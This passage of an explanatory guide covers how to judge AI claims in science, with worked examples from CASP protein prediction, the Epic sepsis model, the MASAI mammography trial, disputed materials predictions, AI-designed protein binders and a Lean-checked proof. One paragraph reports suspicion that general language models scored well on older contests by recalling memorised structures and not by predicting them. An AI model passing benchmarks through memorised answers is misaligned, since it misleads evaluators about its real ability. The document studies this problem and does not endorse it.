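In August 2020 one of the judges remarked that the anonymous group 427 had either come close to solving the problem or cheated somehow. Lupas and colleagues could check using a microbe's receptor protein, whose structure could not have been leaked because nobody knew it. They had tried for almost ten years to work it out from their X-ray data and failed. X-ray detectors record how strong the scattered waves are but not their phases (how the waves line up), and a sufficiently accurate model can supply approximate phases. The model from group 427, which was AlphaFold 2, scored about 80 and was good enough to solve the structure. The next best models scored about 55 and were poor starting points.

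Lupas and colleagues concluded that the program could predict the shape of most single proteins that fold into a definite shape, provided it had access to databases of known sequences and structures. The result did not cover how a protein folds, how its shape changes as it works, or what it binds to. A high GDT_TS is also weak evidence about the side chains, the parts of the amino acids that a drug usually touches, because the score uses only one backbone atom from each amino acid.

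CASP's proteins are on average harder to predict than those in the public archive, so the scores may understate accuracy on the archive as a whole. But every CASP protein comes from a laboratory that managed to measure its structure, so the contest provides little evidence about proteins whose structures nobody can measure.

### What later rounds found

*Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2024 round, which had 101 targets. Most of the successful methods used some version of AlphaFold.

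| Task | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Single proteins | For most, about as close to the measured structure as experimental error allows |
| Complexes of several proteins | A median of about 0.8 out of 1 for the contacts between them |
| Antibodies bound to their targets | Poor scores on three of eight, despite one group's impressive results |
| Position of a small molecule on a protein | About half of AlphaFold 3's predictions were within 1 ångström |
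| Strength of that binding | A rank correlation of only 0.42 |
| RNA with no known relative | Almost all poor, with deep learning no better than older methods |
| Molecules with several distinct shapes | Accurate structures of previously unknown shapes for one of ten targets |

A rank correlation of 0.42 means that, without ties, a method puts about 71% of pairs of molecules in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Teams did no better in a second attempt, when they had the measured structures of the complexes, so knowing more accurately where a molecule sits would not have been enough to predict how tightly it binds. The positions were relatively easy to predict because the proteins were well-known drug targets and the archive already held related complexes.

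The single-protein result has exceptions too. *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction* (Abriata and Dal Peraro, 2025) lists local details, irregular regions and the effects of mutations as remaining weaknesses. The weakness on mutations is consistent with Masters and colleagues' tests on altered binding sites.

Users also need to know which predictions to trust. In 2024 the organisers gave teams about 8,000 models for each protein and asked them to pick the most accurate. AlphaFold 2's own confidence estimates were better for this than any outside method. For single proteins, the model chosen this way typically scored only about 0.02 below the best available, on a scale from 0 to 1.

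The first rankings from the 2026 round came out at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026) list several first places for a team from Nankai University and a supercomputing centre in Tianjin. Their Chinese news report, *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, is based on information from the centre itself. The team's system runs several prediction programs and chooses among their results. First place shows that a team did better than its rivals, but not how closely its predictions matched the measured structures. Average scores will also be hard to compare with those of earlier rounds, because CASP told laboratories that a protein was probably too easy if AlphaFold 3 could already model it well.

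Early contests are also no longer blind tests for general-purpose language models, which may have been trained on the structures since made public. Ouyang, in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, cites a recent benchmark in which such models beat the best automated methods of the early contests under the same conditions, and suspects that the models recalled the structures. Zheng (2026), in *Dream-Folding-Bench*, found that coding agents predicted structures reasonably well with access to databases and much worse without them. That alone doesn't prove memorisation, since AlphaFold 2 also relies on databases. Testing on unreleased structures would distinguish memorisation from prediction that draws on databases.

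### 160 teams and six outcomes at age 15

A blind contest can also show that nobody can yet do a task well. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), Matthew Salganik and colleagues describe the Fragile Families Challenge, in which the best score was 0.23, as noted earlier. Teams received survey data on children from birth to age nine and predicted six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and material hardship. They could train on the outcomes of half the families. The organisers held back the rest and kept most of those secret until the end.

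The best score was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple regression with four variables did almost as well as the best entries. Three of its variables described the mother at the child's birth (ethnicity, education and marital status), and the fourth was usually the same outcome measured at age nine.

The 160 teams used many different methods but made their largest errors on the same families, so a lack of skill probably doesn't explain the failure. The teams were probably missing information about those families, or about their later luck, rather than a better algorithm. A protein's sequence largely determines its shape, so CASP teams could predict one from the other once they had enough data and a suitable network. Nobody knows how well a survey at age nine could ever predict a teenager's grades.

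### When the reference answer is wrong

In a contest, the judges treat the measured structure as correct. Some of these structures come from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which gives partial information about the distances and angles between atoms. Scientists then calculate a structure that fits this information. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* compares AlphaFold 2's models of three proteins from the 2020 round with the NMR data themselves. For two of the proteins, the model fitted the data at least as well as the reference structure. For the third, which is very flexible, the reference fitted better. The researchers also used one of the models to produce an improved experimental structure. In 2024, a judge used the submitted models to suggest possible corrections to three other structures.

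Reference answers to calculations can also be wrong. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, and it got 49 final answers right. Several of those had first counted as wrong, but the mistakes turned out to be in the human solutions. If three of 50 reference answers are wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly scores 94%, and scoring 100% requires giving the same three wrong answers.

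Correcting the reference answers can itself introduce bias. If experts recheck only the answers that a model apparently got wrong, its score can rise but never fall. They should also recheck a sample of its apparent successes, preferably without knowing which solution is the model's. Rechecking successes matters more for medical images, where a model trained on doctors' labels may have learned the doctors' mistakes, than for long calculations, where different mistakes are unlikely to lead to the same wrong formula.

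### The sepsis alarm

Epic's sepsis model, which used antibiotic prescriptions as an input, was already running in hundreds of American hospitals when outsiders published a large test of it. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) examined 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model's c-statistic was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic reported in its own documents.

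Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays. At an alarm threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 843 of these (33%) and missed the other 1,709. It raised an alarm in 6,971 stays, so about 12% of the alarms were correct. Most of the correct alarms also gave doctors little new information, because only 183 of the 843 patients had not received antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 stays with an alarm.

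Epic replied that the study had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. This is a fair point about the alarms, since a different threshold would have changed the numbers of missed cases and false alarms. It doesn't explain the c-statistic, which doesn't depend on the threshold. Retraining on local data or using a different definition of sepsis could have raised the c-statistic, but if the model needed such changes to match the figures in Epic's documents, those figures didn't show how it would perform as supplied.

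In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that changed the definition of when sepsis begins and relied less on antibiotic orders. Epic also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. The 2021 figures don't apply to this version, which needs its own outside tests.

Researchers at Michigan later showed that the model's performance depended on when its input data were collected. According to the university's 2024 announcement, the original model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when it could use data from the whole stay. The figure fell to 62% with only data from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. With only data from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood, it was 53%, barely better than chance. This was the only stage when doctors didn't already suspect an infection.

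Even so, the alarm may have helped in the right setting. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial in an emergency department in Cleveland, where doctors and pharmacists received the model's warnings for half the patients. Those patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 for the others, and spent slightly more days alive and out of hospital. The trial had only 598 patients, and the pharmacists' involvement may have mattered as much as the model. But unlike the Michigan study, it could test whether patients did better when staff saw the alarm.

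### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The largest randomised trial of AI in cancer screening is MASAI, in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram (a breast X-ray). In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report on 105,934 women randomly assigned between April 2021 and December 2022 to either this standard method or screening with AI. In the AI group, a program sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for them, so the trial did not test AI on its own.

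Screening found 338 cancers among the 53,043 women in the AI group and 262 among the 52,872 in the other, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). The detection rate was 29% higher in the AI group, at 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0. False alarms were about equally common, at 1.5% and 1.4%. Radiologists in the AI group made 44% fewer readings.

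The most important measure was the number of interval cancers, which appear after a clear mammogram and before the next one. These tend to be more aggressive, and some are cancers the radiologists missed. Over two years there were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

Gommers and colleagues had designed the trial to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. They had set the margin at 20%, so the upper limit of 1.18 was just low enough. This is good evidence that halving much of the reading work did not greatly increase interval cancers, but not that AI reduced them, because the confidence interval includes both no change and a modest rise. To distinguish a 12% fall from chance, the trial would have needed more than five times as many women.

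Gommers and colleagues also counted fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types in the AI group, 43 compared with 59. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least that wide would arise about one time in nine.

*PRAIM Studie*, a German study even larger than MASAI, covered 463,094 women in routine screening. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.7 when they didn't. But they chose when to use it, so the two groups of women may have differed. MASAI avoided this problem by assigning the use of AI at random, and detection still rose.

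The Swedish result is limited to one country, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez says that the trial also did not evaluate long-term outcomes or cost-effectiveness.

### Why better detection may not help patients

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because the women were assigned at random, the two groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Most of the other 65 or so must therefore be cancers that would have been diagnosed after the two years or would never have harmed the women. Early detection may save lives in the first case, but in the second, known as overdiagnosis, it leads to surgery or other treatment that does only harm.

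Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report that 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive. This is reassuring because invasive cancers are more likely to become dangerous, but it isn't conclusive, since some grow very slowly. The next screening round should help show whether AI mainly found cancers early. If it did, radiologists should find fewer in those women in that round.

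Overdiagnosis can also make a test look more sensitive. The trial calculated sensitivity by dividing the number of cancers found at screening by the total of those and the interval cancers, which gives 338/420 = 80.5% with AI and 262/355 = 73.8% without. If the 76 extra cancers found with AI had all been harmless, and AI had prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 338/(338 + 93) = 78.4%. Overdiagnosis alone could therefore have produced more than two thirds of the improvement, without benefiting any woman.

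In other settings the benefit disappears at a later step. Suppose 100 patients are developing sepsis and an alarm detects 90 of them. If doctors are already treating 70 of those, the alarm can change the care of only 20. If staff act on half of these 20 alarms, and earlier treatment saves one patient in five, the alarm saves two lives. Detecting 95 patients instead of 90 would save at most half a life more on average, while getting staff to act on every alarm from the original model would save two more.

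### What TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI ask for

Two sets of guidelines help readers judge clinical studies of this sort. *TRIPOD+AI* (Collins and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that researchers should report when they develop or test a prediction model. They should describe where and when they collected the data, who was eligible, and how they defined the outcome, chose the sample size and handled missing values. They should also report the model's accuracy, with a measure of uncertainty, and whether it did worse for some groups of patients. Finally, they should explain how others can get the model, the code and the data.

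A study can report all this and still be poor. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons and colleagues, 2025) helps reviewers judge quality with 16 questions about how researchers built a model and 18 about how they tested it, grouped under participants and data, predictors, outcome, and analysis. Reviewers use the answers to rate the risk of bias, and separately rate whether the study's patients and setting match the reader's own.

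Both are about prediction, so a model can satisfy them without improving anyone's health. Trials such as MASAI have separate reporting guidelines, called CONSORT-AI.

### After the trial

A tool can change after its trial, and so can the patients it is used on. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, notes in *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography* (2026) that MASAI tested version 1.7.0 of the program. A hospital that buys a later version has to either check that it is at least as good or assume so. The sepsis model's patients changed when COVID-19 arrived. In a second study, Wong and colleagues found that its daily alarms across 24 hospitals then rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

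A hospital can detect this kind of change easily by counting alarms each week. Measuring accuracy in routine use is harder, because treatment prompted by an alarm can prevent the outcome the model predicted. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 50 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 30 of the cases. The records then show sepsis in only 20 of the flagged patients, so the model seems to be right 20% of the time, although 50% would have developed sepsis if untreated. If the hospital retrained the model on these records, it would underestimate the risk to similar patients who aren't treated.

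A hospital can introduce the alarm on a few wards at a time, in random order, and compare wards that have it with wards still waiting. Every ward eventually gets the tool, and the hospital has a fair comparison during the rollout. Later, staff can audit a random sample of cases, including some that the tool cleared, as Brant and colleagues did for retinal screening in India.

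## Is a machine-made discovery real, new and important?

A trial or an audit measures how often a tool is right, but a claimed discovery is usually a single statement, for example that a certain compound exists and nobody had made it before. The tool's record can't establish whether that statement is true, so each of the three questions below needs its own evidence.

| Question | Evidence | Who can judge |
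|---|---|---|
| Does it exist as described? | A measurement, or a proof that a computer can check | People with the instruments, preferably outside the team |
| Was it unknown? | A search of papers and databases, including under other names | Specialists who know the older literature |
| Does it matter? | A use, an explanation, or other work that depends on it | The people who would use it, often years later |

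A discovery can be real, new or important without being all three. Table salt made in a laboratory is real and important but not new. A random string of 100 digits is almost certainly new but has no use.

### Millions of predicted crystals

A program predicts whether a new crystal would be stable by calculating its energy and comparing it with the energies of competing materials made from the same elements. The usual method is density functional theory (DFT), an approximate way of calculating how electrons behave in a solid. Suppose elements A and B already form two compounds, A₂B with an energy of −400 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom and AB₂ with −440. An equal mixture of the two contains as much A as B and has an energy of −420. If the program gives a new crystal AB an energy of −450, the crystal is 30 meV below the mixture and should be stable. At −400 it would be 20 meV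 above the mixture and would tend to break up into the other two compounds. The convex hull is the set of lowest energies that known compounds, alone or mixed, can reach at each composition.

In November 2023, Amil Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that a neural network called GNoME had helped them find 2.2 million structures below the existing hull. Almost 400,000 remained stable when the new structures were also compared with one another. The team called this "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity".

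In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, the experimental chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) asked whether the compounds were credible (possible to make), novel and useful. They read the first 250 entries in a public selection of 2,047, then ten chosen at random from the full database of 384,870. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that met all three tests.

Their main objection is that the predictions put very similar elements in separate, orderly positions. One entry, TbSmSeO₂, has terbium in one set of places and samarium in another, although the two are chemically almost the same. DFT calculations describe a crystal at absolute zero, where some orderly arrangement always has the lowest energy. In a hot furnace, random arrangements have an advantage because there are so many more of them. For equal amounts of two elements sharing the same sites, the advantage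 is

kT ln 2 ≈ 76 meV per shared site at 1,000°C

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. If putting the elements in order saves less energy than this, they will mix at random. Terbium and samarium almost certainly would, and the product would then have the same structure as a lanthanum compound that chemists described in 1960.

Orderly positions also make a crystal less symmetrical, so Cheetham and Seshadri could check the whole database for the problem without making any of the materials. The database's four most common symmetry types, which cover about a third of its entries, all lack a centre of symmetry. In the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), which lists crystals that people have measured, only one of the 24 most common types lacks a centre, and it covers about 1% of structures.

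Usefulness is also a problem. More than 41,000 entries, about 11%, contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium. Merchant and colleagues suggested using some lithium compounds as battery materials, but Cheetham and Seshadri expect many of these to break down at a battery's voltages.

All ten of the random entries had a close relative in the ICSD. This implies with 95% confidence that at least 74% of the database has one, so up to 100,000 entries could still be unlike anything known. Cheetham and Seshadri expect that some are, and they consider the underlying approach sound because the proposed proportions of elements are usually believable. AI Snake Oil's summary, that the 250 entries were "mostly junk", is therefore harsher than the critique itself, which gave no count of bad entries.

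Merchant and colleagues reported that other researchers had independently made 736 of the structures. This is good evidence that the method finds real compounds, but those 736 can't count as new because others had already made them. The result is a very long list of candidates, some certainly real, but none of the new ones has a demonstrated use.

### The robot laboratory

A second paper in *Nature* on the same day seemed to show that such predictions worked. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) described the A-Lab in Berkeley, which reportedly made 41 new compounds out of 58 it attempted in 17 days. The targets came from a public database, the Materials Project, and the team cross-checked them against DeepMind's predictions. People often discuss the two papers together, but *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*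 (2026) points out that Cheetham and Seshadri's critique concerns only DeepMind's list.

In the A-Lab, a model trained on published recipes generates recipes for each target. Robots mix the powders, heat them, grind the product and put it in an X-ray machine. A crystal scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, so the resulting pattern of peaks can be used to identify it. Programs then adjust a model of the crystal until its calculated peaks fit the measured ones. If the target makes up less than half of the product, another program generates a new recipe. The A-Lab tried 353 recipes, and 30% of them produced their target.

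Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed the results in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none of the compounds was new. They found at least one of four faults in 35 of the 36 samples that the original team had reported as containing more than half target compound.

| Fault | Samples |
|---|---|
| The model fits the X-ray pattern very badly | 18 |
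| The team replaced the predicted structure with a disordered one | 8 |
| Nothing shows the predicted order, and chemists already knew a disordered version | 24 |
| The identification is right, but the compound was already in the ICSD | 3 |

One example is Mg₃NiO₄, which the Materials Project predicted as a crystal with magnesium and nickel in separate positions. Chemists have long known that magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix at random in any proportion. The mixture's repeating unit has a width between those of the pure oxides, which are 4.214 and 4.172 ångströms. In the A-Lab's sample the width was 4.203, so the share of magnesium should be about

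x = (4.203 − 4.172) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.74

This is close to the three quarters in the recipe, so the ordinary random mixture explains the measurement. The predicted crystal should also have produced an extra peak near 21 degrees, which was missing.

X-rays can't always distinguish an ordered compound from a random one. Five of the targets were lead compounds in which antimony and another element were supposed to take separate positions. In three of them, the other element scatters X-rays almost exactly as antimony does, so the ordered and random versions produce nearly identical X-ray patterns. Chemists had already reported random versions of all five in the 1980s. Leeman and colleagues note that the compounds are related to Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

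Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the Berkeley group, replied in December 2023 with further data that he said confirmed the compounds, according to Chemistry World. VentureBeat reports that he also conceded that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns better than the A-Lab had. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues responded formally in 2026 with an *Author Correction*, having reanalysed the patterns by hand. They removed one target that had been in the training data by mistake, confirmed 36 of the other 40 reported successes and called four inconclusive. They also wrote that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. Reviewers for *Nature* assessed the work. The paper's title now has "inorganic" in place of "novel", but a summary on the PubMed Central copy still says that the laboratory "discovered and synthesized 41 novel compounds".

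Most of both accounts can be true, because the two groups use different rules. Szymanski and colleagues count a synthesis as successful if it gives either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target. Mg₃NiO₄, which the team obtained by regrinding and reheating the A-Lab's product, is a success by that rule but an already known compound by Leeman and colleagues' rule. The two groups still disagree about whether some samples contained the target at all. The new analysis deserves some weight on that question, because the Berkeley team had the original data, while Leeman and colleagues had to trace the curves from published images. The critics were right about newness, since the team no longer claims that the compounds were new to science. The work is still an advance in automation, because the laboratory made 36 of 57 targets in 17 days of continuous operation.

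### A compound from 1971

A similar dispute followed MatterGen, a Microsoft model that proposes crystals with a requested property. To test it, researchers made one of its proposals, TaCr₂O₆, and found that its resistance to compression was within 20% of the target value. In the sample, tantalum and chromium shared positions at random. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that this was a known disordered compound from the model's training data, which the model had misclassified as a new ordered one. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, date its first synthesis to 1971.

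The compound is real and has roughly the requested property, so MatterGen may be useful for finding candidates. But a search of the training data might have found the same compound, so the compound is weak evidence that the model can generate new ones.

### How often do predicted compounds form?

These cases don't show how often a predicted compound is both real and new. To find out, Di Gianluca and colleagues tested 34 predictions from three public databases by melting the ingredients together with an electric arc and examining the products with X-rays. They counted a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before.

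| What formed | Targets |
|---|---|
| The predicted structure, in a new compound | 3 |
| The predicted structure, already known at the same or a similar composition | 3 |
| An ordered structure other than the predicted one | 2 |
| A disordered version or another random mixture | 11 |
| Several different compounds | 11 |
| Something they couldn't fully identify, without the predicted structure | 4 |

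The success rate was 3 in 34, or 9%. The 95% interval is wide, from about 2% to 24%, because there were so few attempts. Some of the failed targets might form by a slower method. The rate varies greatly with the kind of chemistry. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one group that made 15 of the 16 compounds it attempted, all from a single well-understood family, and another that made none of 15.

A quick check with an existing model would have prevented many of the failures. The model uses only a compound's chemical formula to estimate how likely its elements are to share positions. It gave a probability above 50% for nine of the ten targets that formed a disordered version of the predicted structure, and 18% to 20% for the three new compounds. It is much less useful for predicting the other common failure, in which the ingredients form several different compounds, because many of those targets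 also had low probabilities.

The experiment also shows how hard it is to establish that something is new. The team had excluded compounds that the databases listed as known, but later found papers reporting three of the compounds it had made. One of the three was in the ICSD, although the Materials Project had labelled it "theoretical".

### Proteins that bind

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a study that answered much more clearly whether a discovery was real. Two versions of the company's Claude model ran public design programs to create binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target protein. They had almost no human help after a long initial prompt. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and tested the designs. Adaptyv did not know which model had designed which protein.

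Of 1,320 designs, 354 (26.8%) bound their target. Claude Mythos Preview did best when it worked on one target at a time, where 35.1% of its designs bound, compared with 26.7% when it worked on all the targets at once. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 22.6% working on them all at once. Anthropic puts the typical rate at 10% to 15%, based on results in a public database.

The headline result, binders for 14 of 15 targets, is less informative than these rates. Most targets had at least 90 designs. If each design has only a 3% chance of binding, the chance that at least one of 90 binds is 1 − 0.97⁹⁰, or 94%. Three of 90 designs bound to one hard target, and none bound to another, a bacterial protein with a smooth surface. Anthropic also chose a sixteenth target but left it out because the protein clumped together and spoiled the measurements.

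The strength of binding is harder to explain by the number of attempts alone. Biochemists measure it by K_D, the concentration of binder at which half of the target is occupied. When there is plenty of binder, at concentration C, the occupied share is

C / (C + K_D)

For the target RBX1, the best design in an earlier competition had a K_D of 25.7 nanomolar, and Claude's best had 3.9 nanomolar. At a concentration of 10 nanomolar, the earlier design would occupy 28% of the target and Claude's would occupy 72%. Adaptyv compared Claude's best designs with the winners of six competitions, and Claude's beat five of them.

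The comparisons are informative but imperfect, because competitors had different resources and Claude could use up to 2,500 hours on powerful graphics processors for a single target. A fixed script running the same design programs for the same number of hours would have been a stronger baseline, because it would show how much Claude's own choices added. Claude may also have seen successful designs for the older targets in its training data or online. Anthropic tried to reduce this risk by telling Claude to check that its designs were original and by including two targets from recent competitions. For one of those two targets, Claude's best design bound about 50 times more tightly than the competition's best.

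The binders are real and many are probably new, but their importance is still unknown. The study did not test whether they affect living cells. It also did not determine the structure of any binder attached to its target, so nobody knows whether they attach where Claude intended. Adaptyv lists the later steps towards a drug, from stability and manufacture to tests in cells and animals, and says these proteins have completed only the first stage. Still, the claim was narrow enough to test with one measurement, unlike Anthropic's claim a month later about a disputed enzyme system.

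### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, checking that a result is true can be the easy part. A mathematician or an AI writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program accepts it only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

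Nobody has to read 17 million lines to trust the result. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out:

ζ(s) = 0 and s ≠ −2, −4, −6, … ⇒ Re(s) = ½

A person needs to check that the theorem in the file states the intended result, that the file defines ζ correctly, and that the proof adds no extra assumptions. The computer checks the rest. It can't tell whether a result is new. That was never in doubt here, because the problem was famous and had been open since 1859, but a theorem about an obscure problem still needs a literature search.

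Two months earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had objected to AI companies using such famous problems as a benchmark. In their statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and colleagues accept that AI can now solve major problems, and they question the value of the solutions rather than the correctness of the proofs. They say that treating the problems as a benchmark harms mathematics, because a solution is only a proxy for understanding, the real goal.

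A proof that nobody can follow doesn't explain why the theorem is true. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), the researcher Thang Luong warns of "proof indigestion", with AI producing breakthroughs faster than people can review them. But a proof can be useful even if nobody understands it. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those theorems are now fully proved. A long proof can also be a starting point for a better one. Within five days a 76,000-line version appeared, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that computer checks confirmed this version too.

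### More ideas than laboratories can test

How a field can use AI depends partly on how easily it can check the results. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, points out that a program can generate and score huge numbers of candidates in mathematics, where checking takes almost no time or money. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and may give an ambiguous result. Testing a batch of binders takes a couple of weeks, and showing that one of them is a safe and effective drug would take years.

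In *AI in Science*, a survey by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) from Google, Google DeepMind, MIT and other institutions, scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that about 44% of the 637 scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Of those who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. The survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI, and it can't show that AI caused the backlog.

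A longer list of ideas doesn't by itself produce more discoveries. Suppose a laboratory can test 20 hypotheses a year and one in 20 is true. It makes about one discovery a year, whether it has 40 ideas waiting or 4,000. If an AI helps it choose better, so that one in five of the ideas it tests is true, it makes about four. The useful measure of such a tool is therefore the share of its top suggestions that pass testing, as with the binders.

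One example Google DeepMind gives of Co-Scientist, its system for proposing hypotheses, concerns how some bacteria spread antibiotic resistance. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working this out. Before they published the answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, which ranked the same explanation first out of five. The hypothesis was real and important, but it wasn't new to Penadés, who could recognise it at once only because his team had already done the experiments.

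In the other example, Gary Peltz of Stanford University chose two existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's did. If the five drugs had been divided at random, the two that helped would both have been among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time, so this is weak evidence that it chooses better than an expert.

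Automated laboratories could shorten the queue, but so far they suit only a few kinds of work. The Stanford scientist James Zou told Hall that they mostly run some chemistry experiments, and that anything involving animals is much harder. The results also have to be interpreted reliably. The A-Lab's robots made samples around the clock, but people had to reanalyse the X-ray patterns by hand, and the corrected count appeared more than two years after the first.

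## How to read announcements and press coverage

Readers often have to judge a claim long before a correction like the A-Lab's appears, usually from a news story alone. An accurate story can still leave out what matters most, such as how many cases the researchers tested. Tracing the claim to its evidence rarely takes more than an hour.

### From the headline to the evidence

Suppose a newspaper runs the headline "AI spots pancreatic cancer three years before doctors". The reader should first find the exact claim, a sentence specific enough to be wrong. The headline is too vague because it gives no numbers, but further down the story reports that the program found 80% of cancers up to three years before diagnosis.

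The next step is to find the paper or technical report that describes the test. In this invented example, the test used 200 old scans from one hospital. Half came from people who later developed pancreatic cancer, and the program flagged 80 of those 100. It also flagged 10 of the 100 scans from people who stayed healthy.

The reader should then ask who ran the test and who gains from the result. If the company that sells the program also chose the scans, the result may still be right, but the reader should look for safeguards. For example, Abràmoff founded the company behind the retinal system, but the targets for his trial were set in advance and an outside centre graded the images.

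The denominator is the number that a count or percentage is out of. Half of the people in the study developed the cancer, but among people being screened the share might be one in 1,000. Among 100,000 people, the program would flag 80 of the 100 who will develop the cancer and 9,990 of those who won't, so fewer than 1% of the 10,070 people flagged would develop it.

The comparator is whatever the result is measured against. In this study, the only comparator is the date of diagnosis, because no radiologist looked at the old scans for early signs of cancer. The phrase "before doctors" wrongly suggests that the program was compared with radiologists. A radiologist who did look for early signs might have flagged many of the same scans.

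Last, the reader rewrites the claim to be only as strong as the evidence: "On stored scans from one hospital, a program flagged 80 of 100 people who later developed pancreatic cancer and 10 of 100 who did not. Nobody has compared it with radiologists or tried it in screening." Rewriting the claim also reveals whether the announcement is missing important information, such as the number of cases or what the tool was compared with.

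### How claims grow before they reach the news

Much of the exaggeration in press coverage starts before journalists write their stories. Petroc Sumner and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases on health research from 20 leading British universities, along with the original papers and 668 news stories. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration.

| Exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the press release had it | News stories with it, if the press release did not |
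|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers that went beyond the paper's | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A correlation presented as a cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| An animal result applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

This doesn't prove that press releases cause the exaggeration in the news, because some studies may tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. Rachel Adams and colleagues (2019) therefore ran a randomised trial with 312 press releases, some of which they edited to match the evidence more closely. The trial gave mixed evidence on whether the careful wording reached the news, partly because press officers didn't always use the wording they were assigned. But the edited press releases got news coverage just as often as the others, about 55% of the time. Sumner and colleagues had also found little sign that exaggeration attracts more coverage, so universities seem to gain little from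 exaggerating.

Both studies looked at university research. When an AI company announces a result on its own website, the company has often built the tool, run the test and written the press release itself, so journalists may have no earlier, more cautious version to compare the announcement with.

Sometimes the exaggeration is already in the paper. Constanza Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2023) examined 152 studies of medical prediction models built with machine learning. In 86 of them, the researchers recommended using the model in practice, but 74 of those 86 articles contained no external validation. Readers should therefore check a paper's conclusion against its results. Researchers also tend to leave failures out of their papers, as McGreivy and Hakim found in their review of equation solvers.

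### "Discovers", "autonomous", "outperforms experts" and "years of work in days"

Some phrases appear in so many announcements that it helps to know in advance what to ask about them.

"Discovers" can mean that a program proposed an idea, noticed a pattern in data, found an old paper or produced something that a laboratory then confirmed. Readers can replace the word with whichever of these happened, and be equally specific about "new." The A-Lab's compounds were new to the system that predicted them, but the team later wrote that the compounds were not necessarily new to science.

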